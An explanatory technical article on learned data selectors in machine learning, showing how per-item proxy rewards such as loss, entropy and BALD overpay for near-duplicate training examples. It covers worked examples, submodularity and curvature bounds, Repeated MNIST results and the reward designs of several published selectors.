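# Learned data selectors that earn reward from redundant data without improving training

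## How a learned data selector works and what it is paid for

Data selection is the choice of which examples a machine learning model trains on. Large training sets contain repetition, and every example takes computing time, so engineers filter, rank and sample the data before training. Traditionally, they use fixed rules, such as dropping very short documents or keeping the images that a classifier gets wrong. A learned data selector replaces these rules with a small model that adjusts its choices according to feedback. Several recent designs use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and comes to favour those that scored well.

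A model trained on the data such a selector picks can be more accurate than one trained on the full dataset. In *Data Agent*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on 60% of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the selection changing during training. It reached 76.8% accuracy, against 76.4% with all the data. In *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning*, Jha, Gupta and Nandi (2025) had selectors pick 5% of a hate-speech dataset. The best of those subsets gave 94.0% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the full dataset. But on two of their other three datasets, no selected 5% matched the full data.

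Engineers want to know how much a selector improves the trained model, but measuring this is slow and takes a lot of compute, so they reward the selector using a signal that is easier to compute. If that signal scores each example separately, the selector can earn reward repeatedly from examples that all teach the same thing.

### The selection loop

Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Curator*, write the loop out as an algorithm. Their setting is a language model learning to solve reasoning problems, and their pool (the collection of candidates the selector may choose from) is a large fixed bank of such problems. One round goes like this:

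1. The program draws a batch of candidate problems from the pool, using fixed odds.
2. The selector scores each candidate and samples a smaller training batch, favouring high scores.
3. The language model attempts each chosen problem several times, and a separate reward model grades the attempts.
4. The language model updates its parameters on the graded attempts.
5. The program compares the model before and after the update and estimates, for each chosen problem, how much the update helped.
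6. The selector updates its own parameters on those estimates.

This loop trains a language model, which earns reward for solving problems, and a selector, which earns a separate reward for choosing them. The discussion below concerns the selector's reward.

The selector gets feedback on a problem's worth only if it chooses that problem, so Gu and colleagues give every candidate a minimum chance of selection. A problem's worth also changes during training, because a model that has mastered a type of problem gains little from more of it.

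In reinforcement learning, the selector's input is called the *state*, and the rule that turns it into a choice is called the *policy*. The policy is usually a small neural network (three layers in Data Agent). Data Agent's state is the trained model's internal representation of one image, which carries information about the image and the model's progress but not about the other images in the batch. Jha and colleagues sort their examples into groups of similar texts and use the set of groups already chosen as the state. This difference matters for redundancy because, within a single round, a policy whose state leaves out the rest of the selection cannot tell the first example of its kind from the fiftieth.

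The *action* is the selector's choice, which may be a weight between 0 and 1 for each image, as in Data Agent, or the addition of one more group, as in the work of Jha and colleagues. The *reward* is the number the selector receives after that choice.

The selector also has a *budget*, a limit on how much data it may take. *RL-Selector* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) fixes a target share of the dataset and keeps the final selection within one percentage point of it. In *FrameScope* (Zhu and Yoon, 2025), the budget is the number of camera frames that a vehicle may send to a remote model for labelling. Redundant examples would otherwise waste little more than computing time, but under a budget they also take places that more useful examples could have had.

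### Training value and the signals that stand in for it

The training value $V(S)$ of a set $S$ is how much training a model on $S$ improves its performance on held-out data (data kept out of training). The ideal selector would find the set with the highest $V(S)$ that fits the budget. Jha and colleagues state the same goal in terms of error, as finding the set of at most $K$ examples that gives the lowest test loss after training.

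Nobody can compute this for every set. A pool of only 100 examples contains about 17 trillion sets of ten, and valuing each one means training a model on it and testing the result. Sampling a few sets instead still takes too much compute for routine use. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) describes the direct approach, in which the selector proposes several sets, a fresh model trains on each, and the validation losses serve as the reward. Every update of the selector then takes several complete training runs, and even five per update quickly require a prohibitive amount of compute.

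The value of one example raises a further difficulty, since it depends on the company the example keeps. The marginal value of an example $x$, given a set $S$ already chosen, is

$$V(S \cup \{x\}) - V(S).$$

Suppose two photographs of the same rare road sign are taken a moment apart, and training on either one alone raises a detector's accuracy by 3 points. Training on both might raise it by only 3.1 points. The second photograph added then has a marginal value of 0.1 points, even though it would be worth 3 points alone.

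It is easy to lose the $S$ from the notation. Zhu and Yoon define the goal of frame selection as maximising a sum of contributions, one for each selected frame, and call each term the frame's marginal contribution to performance. But the term depends on the frame alone. Taken literally, the formula credits a copy with as much as the original. (The score that they go on to build does consider how new a frame is relative to earlier ones, so their working method is better than the formula suggests.)

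A proxy reward is the measurable signal that a selector maximises in place of training value. Some proxies are close to training value. Jha and colleagues train a smaller language model on a sample of the chosen groups and reward the selector according to how that model's validation loss changes when a group is added to the set. This reward is set-level: it scores the chosen examples together, so a group that repeats earlier ones can receive a lower reward. Data Agent computes its reward from the model's ordinary processing of each image, combining the error on that image with the uncertainty of the prediction. This needs no validation set and almost no extra computation, but the reward is per-item, so it scores each example without regard to the others chosen. The reward used by Gu and colleagues falls between the two. They start from the improvement of the whole model and split it into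 one share per problem. They defend this approximation for small updates, while noting that the chosen problems all act on the model together.

### Exact copies, near-duplicates and different-looking repeats

Redundancy is overlap in what examples teach, and it varies in degree. *VL-Dedup* (2026), a paper on collections of captioned images, notes that training corpora contain exact copies, near-duplicates, and records that repeat the same meaning.

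An exact copy is identical to the original bit for bit. A near-duplicate differs only in ways that hardly change what the model learns. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of one picture with two different margins and one sentence with some words replaced by synonyms. Other data points are easy to tell apart but still teach much the same thing, such as the paper's example of photographs of two golden retrievers in two parks. The model learns less from each additional retriever photograph, until another one adds almost nothing.

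How much two different-looking examples overlap depends partly on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 web texts into Chinese, French and German and compared gradients, the directions in which training on each text would push a model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts, but in more capable models they were consistently better aligned. The same pool can therefore be more redundant for a stronger model, although the result doesn't show that a strong model treats a translation as a copy. Kazdan and colleagues call two texts "effective duplicates" for a given model if their gradients point in nearly the same direction.

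Many designs guard against duplicates by forbidding the selector from picking the same item twice, but at best this removes exact copies and lets every near-duplicate through. A ban that works by row number stops only a second pick of the same row. To catch a copy stored in another row, the program must compare contents, usually with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. *Dataset Collections* (2026), which deals with 3D medical scans, points out that a minor change in metadata, compression or orientation can produce a completely different hash.

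Large numbers of duplicates can get through. Abbas and colleagues found a cluster containing about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag in a filtered part of LAION, a huge set of captioned web images, even though its compilers had already removed repeats by web address.

Looser matching helps up to a point. For instance, a program can measure how many short runs of words two documents share and discard one of them if the overlap is high. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that this test misses paraphrases, as well as some copies of a single web page collected at different times, when small edits bring the overlap below the threshold. Comparing pixels would not match the two golden retrievers either.

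A ban on selecting the same item twice prevents more redundancy when the items are larger. The selector of Jha and colleagues chooses groups of texts with similar meaning and may not add the same group twice, so many near-duplicates are added or left out together. The ban does not remove near-duplicates within a chosen group.

### Three forms of selection

**Keeping the top *k*.** The selector scores every candidate and keeps the *k* with the highest scores. Data Agent does this with its learned weights. The method is fast, but *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) observes that such ranking discards all interactions between training examples. Similar examples also tend to get similar scores, so if one is selected, its near-duplicates probably are too.

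The selector adds one item at a time until the budget runs out. It can base each choice on the earlier ones, provided that the state records them and the reward reflects them. If neither does, picking in sequence gives the same result as keeping the top *k*, only more slowly. Some selectors must also decide before the full pool is available. In Zhu and Yoon's setting, frames arrive as the vehicle drives, and the selector has to judge each one before the later frames exist.

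**Writing new tasks.** In self-play, a proposer writes training tasks and a solver learns by attempting them. The proposer is effectively a selector whose pool contains every task it could write, so its supply of near-duplicates is unlimited. Once it finds an arithmetic problem that earns a high reward, it can change a name or a number and submit the problem again as a new task. A selector with a stored pool is limited to the near-duplicates already in the pool.

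### A hard scene in two hundred frames

The failure is easiest to see in driving data, where successive frames barely differ. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, with 1,150 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each. At ten frames a second, each scene has 200 frames, and the simulated scenes in *FogDrive* (2026) have almost exactly as many. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes frames a tenth of a second apart as nearly identical, and cuts its own recordings from ten frames a second to two before using them.

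Suppose a pool contains 200 frames of one difficult scene, a foggy night with a cyclist half hidden behind a parked van. The detector does badly on all of them, so a reward based on its error gives each frame a score of 0.9. The pool also contains 200 frames from 200 different scenes, each with a score of 0.6. A top-*k* selector with a budget of 200 frames takes the whole foggy scene, for a total reward of 180 instead of the 120 it would get from the varied set. No frame is picked twice and no two files share a hash, so a check for exact duplicates would not catch the redundancy.

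In *Exploring Diversity-based Active Learning for 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested a fixed rule, with no learned policy, that picks the frames on which the detector is least certain. In real recordings, its picks clustered where the data was densest. A car in slow traffic records more frames of the same stretch of road, so such a rule has more of them to pick from in a traffic jam.

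Extra frames can be useful. In *More Camera Frames, Better Driving?*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a car's path, keeping the scenes fixed and raising the rate from 2 to 12 frames a second. For a model with about 3 billion parameters, the average error on one dataset fell from 1.50 to 0.86 metres; for a far smaller model, it fell only from 1.19 to 1.18. Higher rates also meant more training steps, but on another benchmark the large model kept an advantage after Liu and colleagues matched the number of steps. So a large model may well learn something from the fortieth frame of the foggy scene. But every model in that comparison trained on all the scenes, whereas the selector in the example gives up the other 200 scenes to get its extra frames.

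Once the detector has trained on the batch, its error on the foggy scene drops, and a selector that recomputes its scores each round will move on to other scenes. By then the selector has used up the round's budget, and its policy has received 200 high rewards for choosing frames that look like those in the batch.

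## Why a near-duplicate can be paid for twice

In the foggy-night example, the selector earned 180 points for 200 views of one scene, more than it could have earned from 200 different scenes. This happens when similar frames get similar scores and the reward adds those scores. The sum overstates the value of similar frames because the model learns much of the same information from each one.

### Similar examples get similar scores

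In the paper on RL-Selector, Yang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect near-duplicates to score alike. They compare examples by their *feature maps*, the numbers that a network computes from an image inside one of its layers. Let $\tilde{x}_i$ be the feature map of example $x_i$. Two examples with the same label *ε-cover* each other if their feature maps lie within a distance ε:

$$\|\tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_j\| \le \epsilon.$$

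They then prove three propositions about such a pair:

1. The network's outputs for the two examples differ by at most a constant times ε.
2. The difference between their losses goes to zero as ε does.
3. The difference between their gradients also goes to zero, so training on either example changes the network's weights in almost the same way.

The proofs, which appear in the supplement, *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Data Selection via Redundancy Assessment*, treat the network as a linear model. If the output is $\hat{y} = w\tilde{x} + b$, the result for outputs takes one line:

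$$\|\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_j\| = \|w(\tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_j)\| \le \|w\|\,\epsilon.$$

The loss depends on the output for the correct label. Both examples have the same label, so their losses converge as their outputs do. For the gradients, the supplement derives a bound of

$$\|\tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_j\| \left( \|\tilde{x}_i\|\,\|H\| + \|g\| \right),$$

where $g$ and $H$ contain first and second derivatives of the loss. This shrinks with ε too, although the derivation drops the higher-order terms.

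Real networks are not linear, and the linearity assumption matters more for some of these results than for others. The last layer of a classifier is usually linear, so two images with close features just before that layer get close outputs. The gradient result requires the features to be close at the layer whose weights are changing. Two images can have similar features at the last layer but quite different ones earlier, so their effects on the earlier layers may differ. The propositions also describe what happens as ε approaches zero and don't give a distance at which two photographs count as redundant.

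Near-duplicates earn similar rewards only if they share a label. If an annotator mislabels one of two identical images, the images have the same features but very different losses, and a reward based on loss will be much higher for the mislabelled one.

With those limits, the propositions apply to most cheap per-item rewards, because such rewards usually start from a model's outputs, losses or gradients. Both parts of Data Agent's reward, for instance, come from the outputs, and its policy, which works from an image's features, will tend to give two close images similar weights. (RL-Selector uses feature distances in its own reward.)

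### Scores add up, but value does not

A per-item reward pays for a set $S$ by adding up the scores of its members:

$$R(S) = \sum_{x \in S} r(x).$$

A function of this form is *additive*. The training value $V(S)$ often behaves differently, with each new example adding less as the set grows. Mathematicians call a set function *submodular* if it has such diminishing returns. Formally, for any set $A$ inside a larger set $B$, and any item $x$ outside both,

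$$V(A \cup \{x\}) - V(A) \ \ge\ V(B \cup \{x\}) - V(B).$$

Even if the per-item score $r(x)$ is exactly the value of training on $x$ alone, the sum of the scores can still be higher than the value of the set. If the set is built one item at a time, its true value is the sum of the items' marginal values. With diminishing returns, no item's marginal value can exceed its value alone, so the total reward is at least as large as the true value. The excess is the sum of the differences between each item's value alone and its marginal value. For the two road-sign photographs in the earlier example, the reward would be 6 points and the value 3.1.

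The excess reward grows with redundancy, so a set full of repeats can earn more than a varied set with a higher true value. If the reward were instead twice the true value for every set, the best set would still earn the most.

How far the sum can mislead depends on a quantity called curvature. In a pool $P$, the curvature of $V$ is

$$\kappa = 1 - \min_{x \in P} \frac{V(P) - V(P \setminus \{x\})}{V(\{x\})}.$$

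The fraction compares what an item adds when everything else is already there with what it is worth alone. Curvature is 0 if no item ever loses value and 1 if some item loses all of it. Iyer, Jegelka and Bilmes (2013), in *Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions*, show that if extra items never reduce the value of a set, then

$$(1-\kappa) \sum_{x \in S} V(\{x\}) \ \le\ V(S) \ \le\ \sum_{x \in S} V(\{x\}).$$

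A top-*k* selector with perfect per-item scores therefore always gets at least a share $1-\kappa$ of the best possible value, where $\kappa$ is the pool's curvature. This guarantee is useful when the curvature is low. But if the pool contains even one item that adds nothing once its copy is present, the curvature is 1 and the guaranteed share is zero. Curvature is a worst-case measure, so one such pair has this effect even in a pool of a million items, where the actual damage would be tiny.

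Training value does not always show diminishing returns, the property called submodularity. A classifier needs examples of both cats and dogs to learn to tell them apart, so the first dog is worth more after some cats than before them. Yang and colleagues describe a related "group effect", in which combining high- and low-scoring examples can change a model's performance significantly. The case against adding scores requires only that near-duplicates be worth less together than the sum of their separate values, not that returns diminish everywhere.

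### The overpayment in BALD

The excess reward for near-duplicates has an exact formula under one widely used score, BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement). BALD comes from active learning, in which a program chooses unlabelled examples for a person to label. Labels are expensive, so the program tries to pick the examples whose labels would be most informative. BALD scores an example by how much its label would reveal about the model's parameters.

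BALD needs a model with many plausible parameter settings, which act as different versions of the model. One common way to get these versions is to switch off random parts of a network, a technique called dropout. If $\omega$ stands for the parameters and $y$ for the unknown label of image $x$, the score is the mutual information between them:

$$I(y;\omega) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,[H(y \mid \omega)].$$

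$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual versions' predictions.

For example, suppose half the versions assign probability 1 to an image being a 4 and the other half assign probability 1 to it being a 9. The averaged prediction is 50/50, but each version's own prediction has no uncertainty, so the score is 1 bit. If every version instead predicted 50/50, the average would be the same, but the score would be zero, because the versions make the same prediction and the label would not help choose between them.

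A near-copy of the image on which the versions disagree also scores 1 bit, so the two images score 2 bits in total. But every version gives the copy the same label as the original, so the two labels are either both 4 or both 9. Labeling the original therefore also determines the copy's label, and the pair carries only 1 bit of information.

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) proposed *BatchBALD*, which scores the whole batch together, using the mutual information between all $b$ labels and the parameters.

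1. BALD adds up the separate scores, which gives $\sum_i H(y_i) - \sum_i \mathbb{E}_\omega[H(y_i \mid \omega)]$.
2. BatchBALD computes $H(y_1,\dots,y_b) - \mathbb{E}_\omega[H(y_1,\dots,y_b \mid \omega)]$.
3. Once the parameters are fixed, the model treats the labels of different images as independent. The entropy of independent labels is the sum of their separate entropies, so the last terms of the two expressions are equal.
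4. Subtracting BatchBALD's score from BALD's cancels those terms and leaves

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{b} H(y_i) - H(y_1,\dots,y_b).$$

$C$ is the *total correlation* of the labels. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the predicted labels are all independent of one another. Kirsch and colleagues proved that BALD's total is never below BatchBALD's. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) and *Speeding Up BatchBALD* (Kirsch, 2023) separately identified the difference between the two totals as the total correlation.

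The same equation can be turned around:

$$\text{summed BALD score} = \text{joint information} + \text{total correlation}.$$

A selector that maximises the summed score therefore earns one point for each bit of information in its batch and another for each bit of overlap. If two batches carry the same information, the more redundant one earns a higher reward.

### Ten readings of one room

Measurements with Gaussian (bell-curve) errors are simple enough to analyze by hand. Suppose a selector can buy ten noisy thermometer readings in a building whose rooms have unrelated temperatures, and its goal is to learn as much as possible about the building. A room's signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of its temperature before any measurement, divided by the variance of the thermometer's error.

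For a set of such readings, *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) gives the information as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \det\!\left(I + \frac{K}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

with the logarithm taken here to base 2 so that the answer is in bits. $K$ is a table of how strongly the measured quantities vary together, and $\sigma^2$ is the error variance. For one reading with ratio $r$, the formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+r)$.

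Suppose one room has a ratio of 1.2 and ten other rooms each have a ratio of 1. A reading in the first room scores 0.57 bits, and a reading in any other room scores 0.50. If the selector takes ten readings in the first room, with independent errors, their scores add up to 5.69 bits. But because all ten measure the same temperature, together they provide only $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 10 \times 1.2)$, or 1.85 bits, of information. If it instead takes one reading in each of the other ten rooms, the total score and the information are both 5.00 bits, because the readings don't overlap.

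| Ten readings | Sum of separate scores | Joint information |
|---|---|---|
| All in the first room | 5.69 bits | 1.85 bits |
| One in each of the other ten rooms | 5.00 bits | 5.00 bits |
| One in the first room, nine in others | 5.07 bits | 5.07 bits |

A selector rewarded with the summed score takes all ten readings in the first room and gains about a third of the information it could have. The gap between score and information widens as the budget grows. A hundred readings of that room would score 56.9 bits but provide only 3.46 bits of information.

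The result doesn't depend on the ratios being as close as 1.2 and 1. The selector would stay in the first room even if the ratio in the other rooms were as low as 0.3, although ten readings across those rooms would still carry slightly more information than ten readings of the same room. Below about 0.29, the repeated readings would be the better choice. The summed score therefore picks the worse set in a wide range of cases, and even a tiny advantage per item is enough to cause this.

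Maio and Alexanderian (2025), in *On submodularity of the expected information gain*, prove that information of this kind always has diminishing returns when the measurement errors are uncorrelated. They study where to place sensors, and their proof gives the exact loss from overlap. Leaving out the factor of one half, a reading $v$ adds $\log(1+\alpha_{vv})$ to the readings already chosen. If another reading $w$ comes first, $v$ adds only

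$$\log\!\left(1 + \alpha_{vv} - \frac{\alpha_{vw}^2}{1+\alpha_{ww}}\right).$$

$\alpha_{vv}$ and $\alpha_{ww}$ measure the strength of each reading relative to the noise, and $\alpha_{vw}$ measures their overlap. For two readings of the first room, all three equal 1.2. The second reading's effective ratio falls from 1.2 to 0.55, and its value falls from 0.57 bits to 0.31. By the tenth reading, the value is down to 0.07 bits. It never reaches zero, because each extra reading averages away a little more of the error. Similarly, a near-duplicate can have some value but much less than its score.

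Subtracting the overlap between each pair of items from the sum is quick to compute, but it can subtract too much because it counts the same shared information repeatedly. In the first room, any two readings share 0.25 bits. Ten readings make 45 pairs, so the correction subtracts about 11.5 bits and leaves a score of about −5.8. Kirsch tested this correction on images of handwritten digits. It matched BatchBALD with batches of ten, but with larger batches the scores became negative and the method started to favor uninformative images, eventually doing worse than random selection.

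### Repeated MNIST

In 2019, Kirsch and colleagues tested the effect of duplicates with a dataset they called Repeated MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images. They stored each training image three times and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so no two copies were identical. A small network started with 20 labelled images, two of each digit. In each round, the program chose ten more images, obtained their labels and retrained the network from scratch. The researchers ran six trials and reported the median.

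BALD did worse than picking images at random. BatchBALD, which uses the same kind of information but scores the ten images jointly, was unaffected by the copies. The BALD runs had no obvious handicap, because their scores were computed with fresh dropout noise, which usually improves BALD's performance.

They also varied the number of copies and counted the labelled images that each method needed to reach 90% accuracy:

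| Extra copies of each image | BALD | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 |
| 1 | 160 | 100 |
| 2 | 280 | 100 |
| 4 | 300 | 100 |

With two extra copies of each digit in the pool, BALD needed more than twice as many labels as it did without them. The pool still contained all the original digits, so the copies only gave the selector more chances to earn the same score.

Later experiments confirm the result for BALD. In *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the dataset with three copies of each image and the same amount of noise, and BALD again did worse than random selection. Rubashevskii and colleagues used each image four times and found that BALD selected many similar images and was less accurate than the other methods.

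Joint scoring did less well in a second experiment. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of repeats from one to four, BatchBALD's accuracy after 130 labels fell from 91.7% to 88.1%, while random choice went from 88.7% to 89.5%, so BatchBALD lost its whole advantage. Zhang and colleagues were presenting a rival method, which stayed above 92% throughout, and BatchBALD's results varied considerably between runs. Still, the drop conflicts with the original experiment, where the number of labels BatchBALD needed stayed at 100, so whether copies affect BatchBALD may depend on details of the setup.

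Noisy labels are one possible weakness. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (Ober, Diethe and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy problem in which BatchBALD filled a batch of two with the same point twice, in a region where the model considered labels very noisy. When labels are close to coin tosses, one label gives little information about the next, so the total correlation is small and the joint score hardly penalizes a repeat. This can be correct if each label is a fresh measurement, since ten tosses of a coin reveal more about its bias than one. But a person who sees two almost identical blurred digits will probably give both the same label, right or wrong. The second label then adds nothing, but BatchBALD overvalues it because it assumes that labels are independent once the parameters are fixed.

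The planted copies also make Repeated MNIST an extreme case. On EMNIST, a similar dataset with letters as well as digits, BALD did no better than random choice even without added copies, and BatchBALD chose a more varied mix of characters. The result was milder when Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, tested BALD on 500,000 traffic-camera images that included duplicates, choosing 100 at a time. BALD did only slightly worse than two methods that don't always pick the highest-scoring images, and all three beat random choice. A per-item score can therefore still be useful on data with natural duplicates.

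None of these experiments trained a selector. The program took the images with the highest scores under BALD, which is a fixed formula. The results show that the reward favours redundant batches and that such batches can make a worse model, but they don't show a learned policy learning to exploit this. A policy trained to maximise summed BALD scores would have the same incentive, but it might learn to follow the scores only roughly, which could lead it to pick fewer duplicates than the program did. It might also learn which kinds of image score well and seek them out in later rounds.

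### When the incentive fades

A selector can earn reward twice for near-duplicates only when it makes several picks from the same set of scores. If the program retrains the model and rescores the pool after every pick, a copy of the last pick no longer scores as high.

In the thermometer example, a selector that updates its scores between picks still starts with a reading in the first room, at 0.57 bits. A second reading there would then score only 0.31, so the selector moves to another room at 0.50. It ends up with one reading in the first room and nine elsewhere, which is the best set of ten available. *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (2026) breaks the information from such one-at-a-time selection into one term per pick. Pick $n$ contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+r_n)$ bits, where $r_n$ is the item's signal-to-noise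 ratio given the uncertainty left by the earlier picks. Because each updated score already accounts for the earlier picks, the scores add up to exactly the joint information.

BatchBALD imitates this process without retraining. It adds one image at a time to the batch and computes how much information the next label would add if the labels of the earlier picks were already known. Kirsch and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, retraining after each pick does at least as well as BatchBALD. On ordinary MNIST, BALD performed best when it chose one image at a time, and its accuracy dropped substantially as the batch size rose to 40. BatchBALD with batches of ten came close to BALD's one-at-a-time result.

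The 2021 experiments by Kirsch and colleagues show how quickly scores go out of date. They started with a network trained on 20 MNIST images to 73% accuracy and used BALD to choose one image at a time. After roughly 50 picks, the images that had ranked highest within the top 1% of initial scores tended to rank lowest within that group, because the network had since trained on similar images. The order of the other images changed much less. So a selector that relies on old scores makes its largest errors on the items it ranks highest.

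They then froze the scores and kept picking from the old ranking. Starting from 20 labelled images, the frozen scores worked as well as fresh ones until the training set reached about 40 images, and then accuracy fell behind. Starting from 120 images, when the network was already at 93% accuracy, fifty picks from frozen scores did as well as fifty with rescoring. Kirsch offers an explanation based on total correlation. As a model sees more data, its plausible parameter settings converge, and its predictions for different images become nearly independent. The overlap term shrinks, and the summed score approaches the joint one. For BALD, the incentive to pick copies is therefore strongest early in training and in large batches.

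Retraining after every pick is usually far too slow, so practical selectors choose many examples between updates and can be rewarded twice for near-duplicates picked in the same round. Rescoring also works only if an example's score falls once the model has trained on a similar one. BALD's score falls because it measures a disagreement that a label helps to resolve. A reward for high error may not fall. For example, if an image is too blurred for any model to classify, its error stays high, and the selector can collect the reward for its copies round after round.

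## Rewards for difficulty, uncertainty and measured improvement

Some designs reward high error. One of them, Data Agent, the image selector introduced earlier, also rewards uncertainty. Other designs train the model first and then reward the improvement, which in principle removes the extra reward for repeats.

### The reward in Data Agent

For an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, Data Agent's reward starts with the model's training loss:

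$$R_{\text{diff}} = \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

For a classifier, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. To it, Yang and colleagues add the entropy of the prediction over all classes $c$:

$$R_{\text{conf}} = -\sum_c p_\theta(c \mid x_i)\,\log p_\theta(c \mid x_i).$$

The loss alone could miss an image that the model classifies correctly but is unsure about, such as one near the border between two classes. Yang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that images with higher loss produce larger updates to the model, and that the expected information gain from training on an image is proportional to its entropy.

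The two signals are combined with a weight $r$ that the program computes from their variances:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R_{\text{diff}})}{\mathrm{Var}(R_{\text{diff}}) + \mathrm{Var}(R_{\text{conf}}) + \epsilon}, \qquad R = r\,R_{\text{diff}} + (1-r)\,R_{\text{conf}}.$$

The signal that varies more across images gets more weight. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The policy is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. One small network outputs a selection weight for each image and another predicts future reward. PPO makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than predicted. The program then trains the classifier on the $k$ images with the highest selection weights.

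A copy chosen in the same round as the original earns the same reward, because no term in the reward compares an image with the others chosen. Loss and entropy depend only on the image, its label and the current model. The variances depend on many images, but they produce a single $r$ that applies to all of them, so they cannot lower a copy's reward relative to the original's. PPO also takes later rewards into account, but those are per-item rewards too.

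### Which copies keep earning reward

When the model can learn the copied examples, the selector earns excess reward for about one round, because training on some copies lowers the reward for the rest. For example, the loss is 1.61 when the model gives the right label a probability of 0.2, and it falls to 0.11 if training raises that probability to 0.9. Entropy usually falls too.

Mislabelled copies can earn reward for longer. Suppose a photograph of a cat has the label "dog". As the model gets better at recognising cats, it may give that label a probability of only 0.01, for a loss of 4.61. The entropy is low because the model is confident, so the total reward depends on $r$. Mislabelled images also raise $r$, because they increase the variance of the losses. For example, if both signals have a variance of 0.05 in a clean pool, $r$ is 0.5. If mislabelled images with losses 4.5 above the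 average then replace 2% of the pool, and the variance of the entropy stays the same, $r$ rises to about 0.9.

A large network may eventually memorise a wrong label, which ends the reward, but it cannot memorise conflicting labels for identical images. Suppose half the copies of an image have the label "cat" and half "dog". The model makes the same prediction for every copy, so the best it can do is predict 50/50. The loss on each copy and the entropy are then both 0.69, so the reward is 0.69 for any value of $r$, however long training continues. An image that the model has learned, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, would earn between 0.11 and 0.33, depending on $r$.

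Ambiguous images cause a similar problem. Data Agent's entropy reward is the first term of BALD, without the term that BALD subtracts from it. An image on which every version of the model predicts 50/50 therefore earns the highest possible entropy reward for two classes, although its BALD score is zero.

Yang and colleagues tested their selector with noisy labels on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. With 20% label noise and a budget of 30% of the data, a model trained on the selected images reached 41.9% accuracy, compared with 36.1% for random selection. But for this test they added another signal that measures how well an image matches its label, so the result doesn't show that a selector using only loss and entropy would avoid mislabelled images.

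### Do the benchmarks contain enough duplicates?

Without added noise, Data Agent clearly beats random selection. This table shows its accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, where training on all the data reaches 45.0%. The random baseline draws a new subset in every epoch (pass through the data), which makes it much stronger than a fixed random subset.

| Share of data | Random, redrawn each epoch | Data Agent |
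|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41.5% | 44.9% |
| 50% | 42.8% | 47.0% |
| 70% | 43.1% | 49.4% |

Both signals contribute. With half the data, loss alone gives 45.0% and entropy alone 45.8%. The selector also beat random choice at object detection, using only the loss. With 70% of the MS-COCO photographs, it scored 38.5 on the standard precision measure, compared with 37.5 for random choice. A per-item reward can therefore work well, even with top-*k* selection.

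These benchmarks are a weak test of redundancy, however. They consist largely of separate photographs rather than successive video frames, and Yang and colleagues do not report adding copies or measuring how similar the selected images were. The budgets are also large. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images, so a selector with a 50% budget picks 50,000, and 200 wasted on one scene would be only 0.4% of the budget.

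The danger is greater if copies are common throughout the pool. Suppose the pool contains three copies of every image, and the budget is still half the pool. If copies get equal weights, a top-*k* selector takes all three copies of the highest-scoring half, so the model trains on 50% of the distinct images in that epoch. A random selection would include at least one copy of about 87.5% of them. Without copies, both methods cover 50%, so the published comparison doesn't measure random selection's better coverage of a redundant pool.

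Yang and colleagues also tried selecting the images with the highest rewards, without the learned policy. This gave lower accuracy than the policy at every budget they tested on Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-100, another image dataset. They think the policy did better because it captures how training changes over time. The policy might also have picked fewer near-duplicates, because it follows the reward only approximately, but the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

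### Rewarding a measured gain

Loss and entropy describe an example before the model trains on it. A selector can instead earn reward for how much the model improves after training. Fang, Li and Cohn (2017), in *Learning how to Active Learn*, trained a selector to choose sentences for people to label, which were then used to train a model to find names in text. After each choice, the program updated the model and rewarded the selector with the change in the model's score on held-out text. A single reward at the end of a long series of choices would have made it harder to tell which ones helped.

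Jha and colleagues apply the same idea to fine-tuning language models. They sort the training texts into 64 clusters of similar texts, and their selector adds one cluster at a time. After each addition, they train a small proxy model on 64 sample texts from every chosen cluster and measure the proxy's validation loss. A budget of 5% allows about three clusters.

The reward is the change in $5 - 2\ln(2L)$, where $L$ is the validation loss. The logarithm magnifies small improvements when the loss is already low. The constants cancel, so each addition earns

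$$2\ln\frac{L_{\text{before}}}{L_{\text{after}}}.$$

Suppose adding a cluster lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.60, which earns 0.446. Adding a second cluster full of near-duplicates then lowers the loss only to 1.58 and earns 0.025. The total is 0.471, the same reward the selector would have earned by adding both clusters at once.

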